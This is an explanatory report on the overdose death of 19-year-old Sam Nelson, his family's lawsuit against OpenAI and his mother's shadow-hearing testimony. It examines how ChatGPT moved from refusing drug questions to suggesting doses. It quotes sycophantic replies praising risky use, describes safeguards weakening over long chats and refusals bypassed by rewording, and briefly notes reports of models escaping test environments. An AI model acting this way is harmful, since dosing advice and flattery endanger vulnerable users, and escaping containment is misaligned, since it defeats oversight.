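# Leila Turner-Scott's call for AI safety legislation after the death of her son, Sam Nelson

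## Who was Sam Nelson, and how did he die?

Sam Nelson, a psychology student from San Jose, California, died of a drug overdose on May 31, 2025, at age 19. For about eighteen months he had been asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how to take drugs, and often how to take them safely. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, discovered the conversations after his death. She shared them with a news site, then sued OpenAI with her husband, Angus Scott. In September 2026 she asked Congress for AI safety legislation at a shadow hearing, an informal session that members hold outside the official committee process and without power to compel witnesses.

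Most of what the public knows about Nelson's life comes from his mother and the chat logs she handed over. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), the first press account, draws on interviews with her and eighteen months of those logs. The family's 57-page court complaint contains much of the same information, and PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) summarizes the complaint at length. The complaint's statements are allegations until a court tests them.

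Turner-Scott told SFGATE that her son was easy-going, had a big group of friends and loved video games. He got good grades at the University of California, Merced. According to the complaint, he was minoring in writing and had a cat named Simba. But the chat logs show that he was dealing with anxiety and depression, and SFGATE concluded from them that he was using drugs heavily to medicate himself.

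Turner-Scott is an attorney. Angus Scott is Nelson's stepfather, although coverage of the lawsuit often calls the couple his parents. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* describes them as a Texas couple, but Nelson died at a home in San Jose.

### Timeline

- Spring 2023: Nelson, then a high school senior, started using ChatGPT. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* gives homework and computer problems as his first uses. A screenshot in the complaint, dated April 25, 2023, shows him asking about current news.
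- Fall 2023: He enrolled at UC Merced.
- November 19, 2023: He asked ChatGPT about kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. This is the earliest drug question that SFGATE reports. ChatGPT refused to answer it.
- January 2024: According to the complaint, he began asking how to combine substances safely.
- May 13, 2024: OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model that the lawsuit blames for the later advice.
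- May 17, 2025: A friend, typing from Nelson's account, asked ChatGPT for help with a possible Xanax overdose. Nelson survived.
- May 30, 2025: Nelson and his mother went to a clinic about his substance use.
- May 31, 2025: He died at home.
- January 5, 2026: SFGATE published its story, by the dating of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI.
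- February 2026: OpenAI retired GPT-4o.
- May 12, 2026: Turner-Scott and Scott filed a wrongful death suit, a civil claim that someone's fault caused a death, in San Francisco County Superior Court.
- September 2026: Turner-Scott took her case to Congress. NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026) reported her appeal on September 18.

### The death and its cause

Nelson had come home for the summer at the end of May. On Friday, May 30, he had a health screening at a Kaiser Permanente clinic and left with a phone number for booking a psychiatrist. That evening his mother took him to Panda Express, his favorite restaurant, and he stayed up late playing video games.

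During the night, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether Xanax would ease the nausea. ChatGPT warned him about the combination but still suggested an amount of Xanax. SFGATE reports that he asked at 12:21 a.m. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts the conversation at around 3 a.m. and adds that he had been drinking. The times may differ only because of time zones, since 12:21 a.m. in California is 3:21 a.m. in New York.

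At about 1:45 p.m., Turner-Scott went to his room to ask whether he wanted anything from Costco. He was not breathing and his lips were blue. She pounded on his chest to restart his heart while Scott called 911. About half an hour later, a paramedic told her they could do nothing more.

The toxicology report came a couple of weeks later. According to SFGATE's account of it, Nelson died from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably depressed his central nervous system until he asphyxiated. The complaint gives the same substances and mechanism. SFGATE also reports that his blood alcohol content was roughly one and a half times California's legal limit for driving.

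Each of the three substances slows the brain. US smoke shops and gas stations commonly sell kratom, which comes from the leaves of a Southeast Asian tree. Its active compounds work on the same brain receptors as opioids such as morphine. Xanax is a brand of alprazolam, a prescription sedative for anxiety. It is a benzodiazepine, a type of drug that strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical. Alcohol also strengthens GABA's effect.

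Breathing depends on clusters of nerve cells in the brainstem, which fire in a steady rhythm and speed up when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Opioid-like drugs suppress these cells and weaken their response to carbon dioxide. Benzodiazepines and alcohol add to the effect through a different mechanism, and also deepen sleep and relax the muscles that hold the throat open. A sleeping person may then fail to gasp or wake up as they normally would. Their breaths become shallow and far apart, the blood runs short of oxygen, which turns the lips blue, and eventually the heart stops. Because the effects add up, a person's experience with one of these drugs doesn't reliably predict how a mixture will affect them.

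Nelson appears to have survived one such mixture already, kratom with Xanax, on May 17. In the conversation that his friend had started, he asked whether the two could blur his vision. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at UC San Francisco, told SFGATE that the blurring could have been a sign that Nelson's nervous system was starting to shut down. Smolin also said that he would never recommend any amount of another depressant to someone using kratom. PPC Land's account of Nelson's final hours, based on the complaint, also mentions blurred vision, along with hiccups, which can indicate shallow breathing.

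Not every report lists all three substances. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) mentions a lethal mix of kratom and Xanax, but not alcohol, in its opening account. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from one of the groups representing the family, also mentions Benadryl, an over-the-counter antihistamine that causes drowsiness, as something ChatGPT suggested. The release gives the cause of death as alcohol, Xanax and kratom, as the toxicology report does.

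It is less certain that Nelson took kratom. He began his last conversation by asking about 7-OH, a related drug with much stronger effects, and SFGATE says he may have been using that instead.

The family's lawyers and the Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), call the overdose accidental. SFGATE's account of the toxicology findings includes no coroner's ruling on whether the death was an accident. Nelson's messages suggest that it was. In his first question about kratom, he wrote that he wanted to avoid an overdose, and on his last night he asked how to settle his stomach. Toxicology cannot establish why he took the Xanax, or whether he took it before or after ChatGPT replied.

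### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

ChatGPT is a product made up of the website and app, the user's account and saved history, and the rules OpenAI builds around them. Its replies come from a model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. OpenAI changes the model from time to time, while the product's name and interface stay much the same. GPT-4o was one of these models, in service from May 2024 to February 2026.

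Nelson used ChatGPT for about a year before GPT-4o came out, so the refusal in November 2023 came from an older model. Dupré reports in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* that he was using GPT-4o by the night of his death. Some accounts of the lawsuit write "ChatGPT-4o", which combines the names of the product and the model.

An AI model can change while keeping the same name. Gizmodo's *Family sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT's advice led to son's overdose death* notes that in late April 2025, about a month before Nelson died, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made it too agreeable and flattering. OpenAI later said that Nelson used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

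### His age and his year at university

Nelson was 18 when he began asking ChatGPT about drugs, whether that was in November 2023, as SFGATE reports, or January 2024, as the complaint says. The two dates are compatible because the November question concerned only kratom, while the complaint refers to questions about combining substances. If he was 18 that November and still 19 when he died, his birthday fell between June and mid-November, and he was 17 when he first used ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. He was therefore a minor when he started using ChatGPT and an adult throughout the drug conversations these accounts describe.

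Several reports say Nelson asked ChatGPT his first drug question before he started university. The confusion probably comes from SFGATE's opening lines, which describe him as on the verge of college in November 2023, although the same article says he had enrolled that fall. Fox News, in a secondhand account, says he was preparing for college at the time. Futurism calls him a college freshman, which fits the enrollment date. Fox News also dates an exchange about cannabis and Xanax to February 2023, while SFGATE dates it to February 3, 2025. The later date is almost certainly right, because the earlier one falls before he is known to have used ChatGPT.

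Even reports on the same complaint differ on his year at UC Merced. SFGATE says he had just finished his sophomore year, the second of four, and Dupré also calls him a sophomore. Engadget calls him a junior, and Deseret News calls him a freshman. PPC Land says he had recently completed his freshman year, and CBS News likewise says he would have been a rising sophomore.

The dates support SFGATE's account. The Star also puts his freshman year in 2023, and a student who started that fall would normally have finished two academic years by May 2025. "Junior" is accurate if it refers to the year he was about to begin. He would still have been a freshman only if he had taken a break from his studies or was short of credits, and none of these accounts mentions either.

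### What his mother knew

Turner-Scott knew that her son used ChatGPT. She told CBS News that she thought of it as a tool for productivity and homework help, and ABC15's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice* also mentions everyday questions. According to the complaint, both parents thought it was a kind of advanced search engine and saw no reason to worry. Ars Technica, citing the complaint, reports that when she once questioned whether it was always reliable, Nelson told her it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet.

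Turner-Scott learned of her son's substance use only in the last month of his life. SFGATE says in one place that he told her about his drug and alcohol use that May, and in another that he told her about his struggles with alcohol, so it is unclear how much she knew about the drugs. The complaint alleges that on June 3, 2024, almost a year before he confided in her, ChatGPT's memory feature stored a note that he had a disorder involving several substances.

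Turner-Scott discovered Nelson's conversations with ChatGPT about drugs in June 2025, about a week after the toxicology report. She had opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details and saw a ChatGPT conversation on the screen. Until then, The Star reports, she had blamed only the drugs. Fox News instead reports that Nelson told her in May that his exchanges with the chatbot had led to his addiction. That is hard to reconcile with the account she gave SFGATE, which Fox was retelling. She told SFGATE that she knew he used ChatGPT but "had no idea it was even possible to go to this level."

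By the time SFGATE published its story, Turner-Scott had spent, by her estimate, more than 40 hours reading the logs. She said then that she did not have the energy to sue. She later said that, as a lawyer, she had also doubted that lawsuits did much for anyone except the lawyers. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, contacted her soon after she went public. Jain told the couple that publicity had not made OpenAI change course but that a lawsuit might, and they sued that May.

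## What did Leila Turner-Scott tell the shadow hearing?

Four months after suing OpenAI, Turner-Scott told members of Congress that her son had trusted ChatGPT like a friend. She said the chatbot at first refused to answer his questions about drugs but later gave him dosage information and assured him that the combination that killed him was safe. She asked who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice and called for AI safety legislation.

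This account of her testimony rests on short press reports, not a transcript. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, summarized her appeal in two sentences, which a Canadian radio station posted at 9:30 a.m. on September 18, 2026. A hearing in Washington is unlikely to have finished by then, so she had probably testified by September 17. NDTV's summary refers only to "the US Congress" and does not name the members who convened the session, the place or the other witnesses. It also includes no response from anyone who heard her. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language news outlet in India, published a report the same day. Its summary likewise states that she testified in Congress that ChatGPT called the combination safe.

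### Her testimony and the evidence for it

According to the complaint, Sam told his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right". Her comparison of ChatGPT to a friend is her own interpretation, and it describes a different kind of trust. People trust a friend because they think the friend cares about them, not just because they expect accurate results, as they do from a search engine. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* reports a similar allegation from the lawsuit, that ChatGPT gradually became a validator of harmful behavior.

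Turner-Scott learned about the refusals and the dosage information by reading the chat logs after Nelson's death. WTAM's *Teen Died Of Overdose After Using AI Chatbot As His 'Drug Buddy'* (2026), a radio station's summary of the SFGATE story, describes the same change: ChatGPT first told Nelson to seek professional help, and later gave him doses, recovery tips and playlists for his drug use. The logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote but weaker evidence of what Nelson did, because a message about taking a drug doesn't prove that he took it. Nelson also didn't type every message, since his friend started the May 17 conversation from Nelson's account.

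Her statement that ChatGPT called the combination safe is harder to match with the records. In SFGATE's account of the last conversation, ChatGPT warned Nelson about taking Xanax with kratom but then suggested an amount of Xanax. According to the ABA Journal, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT recommended the combination without warning him of the risk.

Several things could explain the difference. Turner-Scott may have been describing the effect of the advice. Someone who reads a warning followed by a suggested amount could easily conclude that the amount is safe. She may also have been thinking of earlier conversations. DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose* reports that in the days before his death, Nelson was asking ChatGPT late at night whether certain combinations were safe. Or the press summaries may have simplified what she said.

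ChatGPT's exact wording matters for any law Congress might write. If it falsely said the mixture was safe, a rule requiring accurate warnings would address the problem. If it gave a warning and then a dose, such a rule would not have prevented the harmful advice.

It also matters which combination she meant, because the ABA Journal describes advice to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, but the toxicology report also found alcohol. Even an explicit assurance about Xanax and kratom, though still dangerous advice, would not have covered the mixture that killed him.

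Her case also depends on the inference that the advice contributed to his death. The inference is reasonable, because he was asking about Xanax and the drug appeared in the toxicology report, but it goes beyond what she saw and read.

KMTV 3 News Now, a television station in Omaha, reports that the family's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to protect users, and Turner-Scott has called what her son received "deadly medical advice". Her question to Congress about who is responsible is broader than the lawsuit. A doctor or pharmacist who recommended a dangerous dose could be sued and lose their license. A chatbot has no license, and the company behind it can argue that it never offered medical care. While a court can decide whether OpenAI owes one family damages, Congress can set rules for every company before anyone gets hurt.

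### How a shadow hearing differs from an official one

Committees hold the official hearings in Congress, and the chair normally decides the subject and date. Chairs come from the majority party. In September 2026 Republicans controlled both the House and the Senate, so Democrats could not schedule official hearings.

House rules give the minority party some rights. When a committee holds a hearing, its minority members can demand at least one day for witnesses they choose, but only on the subject the chair has picked. Three members of a committee can also ask the chair in writing to call a special meeting. If the chair declines, only a majority of the committee can overrule the decision, so the minority can't do it alone.

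Any member can hold a shadow hearing. The organizers find a room, invite witnesses and take turns asking questions, so the event can look much like an official hearing. Members also call these events "forums" or "roundtables". In June 2005, for example, House Democrats led by John Conyers met in a basement room of the Capitol to examine the Bush administration's case for the Iraq war. One of their witnesses was Cindy Sheehan, whose son had died in Iraq.

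The members who hold a shadow hearing cannot subpoena anyone, meaning they cannot legally order a person to appear or hand over documents. The House and the Senate hold that power as institutions and delegate it to their committees. A House committee can vote to issue a subpoena or authorize its chair to issue one. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. A company invited to a shadow hearing can decline without legal penalty and keep its internal records out of the discussion.

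Witnesses at a shadow hearing do not usually take an oath. Official committees often require one. A Tech Policy Press transcript shows the chair of a House subcommittee asking witnesses at a June 2026 hearing on AI security to swear to tell the truth. Federal law allows members of Congress to administer oaths in matters before Congress or its committees, and a witness who knowingly lies under such an oath can be charged with perjury. A shadow hearing is outside the committee process, so an oath there would probably have little legal force.

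Turner-Scott's statements still carry risk. She is suing OpenAI, and its lawyers could try to use her public statements against her in court if they conflict with the complaint. Her account of the last conversation is an obvious place to look for one.

Official hearings also leave a better record. The Government Publishing Office printed the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 hearing on chatbots as *Senate Hearing 119-256* (2026). Shadow hearings have no equivalent system, so unless the organizers publish a video or the written statements, the public has to rely on reporters' accounts.

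For a minority party, the main value of a shadow hearing is publicity. Members can draw attention to a subject the majority has not taken up, gather stories in support of a bill, and press committee chairs to hold their own hearing. But the organizers choose the witnesses, and members who disagree often don't attend, so a witness may never face the skeptical questions that would show which parts of her account are strongest.

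### The August request for AI executives to testify

House Democrats had been asking for official AI hearings since the summer. On August 10, 2026, Greg Casar of Texas and 18 colleagues wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath and independent experts to testify about the technology's dangers, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

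The letter was mainly about security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations. The members described an OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access but reportedly got out through a previously unknown security flaw (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also raised the threat to American jobs.

House Democrats also tried to get answers directly from the companies. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. The questions came from a group of House Democrats, not all of Congress as the headline suggests, and OpenAI had no legal duty to answer. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar later complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided the information members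 requested, and set a new deadline of September 15.

The shadow hearing may have been a response to Johnson's inaction, but none of these accounts makes that connection. Casar's press release does not mention a shadow hearing, and its concerns were hacking and jobs, not medical advice. A shadow hearing also could not have met the members' August request, because it could not force any executive to appear.

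Turner-Scott testified while House Democrats were pressing hard for action on AI. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 of them asked Johnson on September 16 to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson indicated the same day that the recess would go ahead. Four members of the House AI Caucus held a separate press conference that day, where each argued that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough.

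The party's leaders made their own appeal on September 17, the day the recess was due to begin. Katherine Clark, the Democratic whip, called AI safety an American and global issue rather than a partisan one. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, talked about a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Turner-Scott described a more ordinary danger, in which a widely used product gave bad advice to someone who trusted it.

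### The parents who testified to the Senate in 2025

Bereaved parents had already made a similar appeal at an official hearing on September 16, 2025, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard sworn testimony about the harm that chatbots had done to children. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls it the first major hearing by US lawmakers on the safety of AI chatbots. The witnesses were Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia, and a mother who testified as Jane Doe, along with two experts, one from Common Sense Media and one from the American Psychological Association. Nelson had died more than three months earlier, but his story was not yet public.

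Raine's son Adam, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him, encouraged harmful ideas and guided him to his death. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Raine told the senators the death was avoidable and that he hoped "by speaking out we can prevent the same suffering" for other families. He asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Turner-Scott blames in her lawsuit. OpenAI retired it five months later.

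Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. "The goal was never safety," Garcia told the subcommittee. CADE Project's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk* reports that the parents called for stronger regulation of the technology.

The senators who led the hearing also wanted new laws. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *AI Hearings* (2025), the Democrat Richard Blumenthal called for companies to test chatbots before release and add safeguards for minors. He suggested the law should treat AI as a product and companies should owe children a duty of care. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair, wanted victims to be able to sue.

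Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, turned down an invitation to testify at an official hearing, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *ICYMI*. Senators could have compelled him to testify only by issuing a subpoena.

Like Adam Raine, Nelson began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and both families say it gradually took on a more personal role. O'Brien's (2025) headline, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, summarizes the Raine family's version of that progression. The families may describe the chatbot in similar ways partly because of their lawyers, since Tech Justice Law has worked on the Raine and Garcia cases as well as Turner-Scott's.

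A chatbot can protect a suicidal user by recognizing signs of distress, refusing to discuss methods, and directing them to a crisis line. But Nelson's drug questions might not have triggered any of those steps, because he was asking how to avoid an overdose. To protect him, ChatGPT needed to recognize that the drugs were dangerous together, refuse to suggest an amount, and tell him to get medical help if he had already taken them.

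Nelson was an adult throughout the drug conversations, unlike Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, who were minors. Much of the discussion in 2025 was about protecting children, but parental controls would not normally have applied to Nelson, and neither would a duty of care that covered only children.

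## How did ChatGPT go from refusing drug questions to answering them?

ChatGPT was still refusing Nelson's questions about recreational drugs in April 2024, but by December it was answering them in detail. OpenAI launched GPT-4o between those dates, and the lawsuit blames the new model. But in 2025 ChatGPT still sometimes warned him before answering in the same conversation, so the launch can't fully explain the change. The memory feature, the length of the chats, Nelson's wording and the model's tendency to please him may all have contributed.

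SFGATE quoted only a small part of the logs it read, and the family's lawyers had reason to pick the screenshots that help their case. Neither selection shows how often ChatGPT refused or warned Nelson over the eighteen months.

### From refusals to personal advice

ChatGPT refused Nelson's question about kratom within four seconds in November 2023. He replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the tab. When he began asking about drug combinations in January 2024, often phrased as "will I be ok if", ChatGPT kept refusing. The last dated refusal that PPC Land (2026) describes is from April 9, 2024, about five weeks before GPT-4o came out.

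The earliest dated answer in the same account is from December 1, 2024, when ChatGPT set out the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. That was nearly eight months after the April refusal, so the dates fit either a sudden change in May or a gradual one.

ChatGPT continued to give warnings. On February 3, 2025, Nelson asked whether he could safely combine a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and it said he could not. After a short back-and-forth, he called the dose moderate, and ChatGPT gave him specific instructions for trying it. Engadget describes another exchange from the complaint in which ChatGPT explained the dangers of taking three drugs in quick succession.

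Nelson's messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month shortly before he died, according to the complaint. The advice also became more personal. On May 2, 2025, ChatGPT offered him two plans for lowering his kratom tolerance and suggested other substances to ease withdrawal, including an addictive depressant that US regulators have not approved. On May 13, it described how a Xanax high would unfold for someone of his weight and tolerance. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that the model regularly "assisted him to choose his next drug".

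When Nelson's friend asked about a possible Xanax overdose on May 17, ChatGPT at first called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, it kept warning about dangerous amounts but also gave advice on reducing his tolerance so that one tablet would have a strong effect. It told him that Xanax could reduce nausea from kratom, which Nelson asked about two weeks later, on the night he died. SFGATE does not say who raised the idea on May 17.

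Nelson then appears to have taken both drugs. He asked about his blurred vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT told him that his central nervous system might be depressed, but also that what he felt was normal and would probably wear off.

SFGATE also quotes a conversation about cough syrup that went on for more than nine hours. ChatGPT wrote a dosing plan based on how intoxicated Nelson wanted to be, made him a playlist and encouraged him to keep texting. When he said he might take twice as much next time, it praised his "harm reduction instincts" and told him "You're doing this right." This was probably the same conversation that the complaint dates to May 26, five days before his death, because the amounts match.

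### Did ChatGPT call kratom and Xanax safe?

According to the complaint, ChatGPT said early in Nelson's last conversation that mixing sedatives with benzodiazepines to reach a drowsy, nodding state is "how people stop breathing". When he then asked about taking Xanax for his nausea, it warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants, such as alcohol. It then suggested a dose and said Xanax could "smooth out" the end of his high. It offered more help if he still felt sick after an hour, including advice about adding an antihistamine.

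The condition about other depressants made little sense, because Nelson had just reported taking a large amount of kratom, which is a depressant. He had also been drinking, but the passages that SFGATE quotes include no question from ChatGPT about whether he had.

News reports differ on whether ChatGPT told Nelson that kratom and Xanax were safe together. CBS News reported that it did, according to the suit. Deseret News (2026) repeated that wording and credited CBS, so it isn't a separate source. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* also uses the word "safe", as did NDTV four months later. But Boing Boing's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT advised drug combos that killed a college student* (2026), citing the complaint, reports that ChatGPT acknowledged the mix "could be risky" and gave dosages anyway. Dupré describes the exchange the same way, and Gizmodo also mentions a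 warning.

The chat records support the accounts that include a warning. In the passages that SFGATE, PPC Land and Engadget quote from that night, ChatGPT never calls the mix safe. It came closer to doing so on May 17, when it told Nelson that blurred vision on the same two drugs was normal.

Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, overstated the point in the other direction when he said in Tech Justice Law's press release that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". Engadget quotes a narrower claim from the complaint, that ChatGPT did not tell Nelson the combination it recommended would likely kill him. That claim is easier to defend, because the earlier remark about breathing was at least a general warning of death.

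According to Engadget, the suit also alleges that ChatGPT suggested Xanax unprompted. Nelson had named the drug himself but had not asked for an amount, and the press release uses "unprompted" only for the dosage.

ChatGPT suggested a dose despite warning that the mixture was unsafe. Because it already had accurate information about the drugs, better medical data alone would not fix this fault. The model would also need to withhold the dose when it gives such a warning.

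### GPT-4o and OpenAI's written rules

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told SFGATE that developers still cannot determine precisely why a model fails. OpenAI could test some explanations by replaying Nelson's messages to saved copies of its models, with the memory feature on and off. Without such a comparison, the timing of the exchanges is the best evidence.

A new model could have changed the answers because chatbots learn when to refuse mostly through training. Once a model can produce text, developers train it further with examples and ratings that reward it for answering some requests and declining others. Each new model goes through its own version of this training, and small differences can change which questions it refuses.

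The complaint alleges that GPT-4o had different behavioral instructions and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to about a week. OpenAI told reporters that the version Nelson used was no longer available, but it did not say that the change of model had caused the harmful answers.

GPT-4o did poorly on OpenAI's own tests of health questions, scoring 32% on "realistic" conversations and 0% on "hard" ones, according to SFGATE. The figures match those for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations for which 262 physicians helped write the grading criteria. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored only 16% overall. But a model that refuses a question can lose points for being unhelpful, so the lower score does not mean that the older model's drug answers were more dangerous. For the same reason, scores can rise even as models become less cautious on the few questions where caution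 matters most.

The complaint also blames the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Staff and contractors can use such a document to write example answers and rate replies, and training then pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes instructions to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use, and to avoid sounding "judgmental" or "preachy". The Model Spec also acknowledged that information alone can influence people.

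OpenAI published the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched. The company said it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from guidance it had already used in training. The published text is unlikely to have shaped GPT-4o at launch, but similar guidance may have, and later updates to the model could have drawn on the Spec.

A model can also follow a rule against preaching and still refuse to recommend a dose, just as a pharmacist can refuse a customer without lecturing. According to Bloomberg Law, the complaint alleges that such tailored medical advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics". If both allegations are true, the bigger problem was probably that ChatGPT had no firm limit on what it could recommend.

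### Memory

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about a user and adds them to the text the model processes before it replies. The model itself stays the same, but two people can ask it the same question and get different answers because one of them has told ChatGPT about past drug use.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI turned memory on by default and that ChatGPT described Nelson's substance use disorder as "severe" in its notes. On June 27, 2024, ChatGPT added a note about his interest in drugs. The family argues that ChatGPT used these details to personalize its drug advice when it should have referred him to professional help. The notes could instead have made ChatGPT more careful, since they recorded a severe disorder.

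Nelson's stored history was full by the time he died, and SFGATE concluded that his past conversations heavily influenced ChatGPT's replies. That is plausible, but a full history is weak evidence of how much any stored note affected a particular answer.

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations makes it harder to keep safeguards consistent, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a summary of the company's May 2025 review of GPT-4o, adds that memory may make a model more eager to please in some situations, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. Neither account compares the answers Nelson received with what ChatGPT would have told a new user.

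### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and please the user even when its replies are inaccurate or bad for the user. It can come from training on human ratings. People rate replies, software turns the ratings into a score called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because people often like to hear that they are right, a model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

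OpenAI has admitted that an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 went badly wrong. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Before a release, it tested promising models on a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage, which would not necessarily show that people were enjoying bad advice.

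The April update cannot explain Nelson's case by itself, because ChatGPT gave him specific advice about Xanax and cannabis in February, before the update, and about kratom on May 2, after OpenAI had begun to roll it back. According to PPC Land's summary, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's original statement, reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), used those words to describe the April update, not all of GPT-4o's behavior since launch.

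A less extreme form of sycophancy could still have affected Nelson before and after the update. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT quickly reversed its position when he showed even mild displeasure. In the cough syrup conversation, it treated his plan to take more as a sign of good judgment, and on May 17 it largely went along with his request not to be worried. When he thanked it affectionately at the end of an exchange about Xanax and alcohol, ChatGPT told him it loved him too. Sycophancy explains these replies better than a lack of medical knowledge.

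### Long conversations and rewording

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules. This likely happens because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far. As the chat grows, the model's earlier answers make up more of that text, and one permissive answer makes another more likely.

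The complaint also alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a compressed context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), so old warnings dropped out of range and each new answer treated Nelson's drug use as more normal. This is compatible with the family's claim about memory, because ChatGPT could keep a short note on his interest in drugs for months while losing the wording of its warnings.

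The May 17 conversation closely fits OpenAI's description, with sound emergency advice at the start and reassurance hours later. The February exchange does not, because ChatGPT gave way after only a few messages. Forgetting also cannot explain the final recommendation, since ChatGPT repeated its warning in the reply that gave the amount. Two days after the family sued, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to recognize risk that builds up over time.

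Nelson's wording also mattered. A model learns to refuse from examples, so it may answer a request that looks less like them, even if the danger is the same. SFGATE found that he often presented his questions as theoretical curiosity. At other times he gave orders, as in December 2024, when he asked what amounts of Xanax and alcohol could kill a person and told ChatGPT not to dodge the question.

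Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, found the same weakness in 2025. They posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs, self-harm and eating disorders. When it refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. They classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. PBS reported that ChatGPT volunteered follow-up information nearly half the time, including playlists for a drug-fueled party. The test shows that Nelson's experience was not isolated, but it did not compare GPT-4o with the model that had refused him.

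On his last night, Nelson openly reported what he had taken, described his symptom and asked a direct question. Rewording his questions helps explain how he got some of the earlier advice, but a safe system would have recognized the danger in his final question as written.

### Could accurate drug information have helped him?

Harm reduction is a public health approach meant to make drug use less dangerous for people who will use drugs anyway. Its best-known measures include syringe exchanges and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. All fifty US states have passed laws to make naloxone easier to get, and researchers have linked those laws to a 9 to 11 percent reduction in opioid deaths.

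Supporters of harm reduction worry that people who are refused an answer may turn to worse sources. Rhana Hashemi, who founded the drug education group Know Drugs, told DoubleBlind that young people "deserve honest, credible information about safety" and lose trust in institutions that only tell them not to use drugs. In his first question about kratom, Nelson complained that he could find little information online. ChatGPT's refusal did not end his interest in the drug, and it included no information about the risks of mixing kratom with other drugs.

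A ban on all drug answers could also have blocked ChatGPT's most useful replies. On May 17 it correctly identified an emergency, and on the night Nelson died it explained that mixing sedatives can stop a person's breathing. Rob Eleveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, which advocates for AI regulation, told SFGATE there was "zero chance" general-purpose models could ever be safe for health questions, because their training data includes so much false material from the internet. Those two replies show that the models can give sound warnings, so his argument is stronger as a reason not to rely on them to do so every time.

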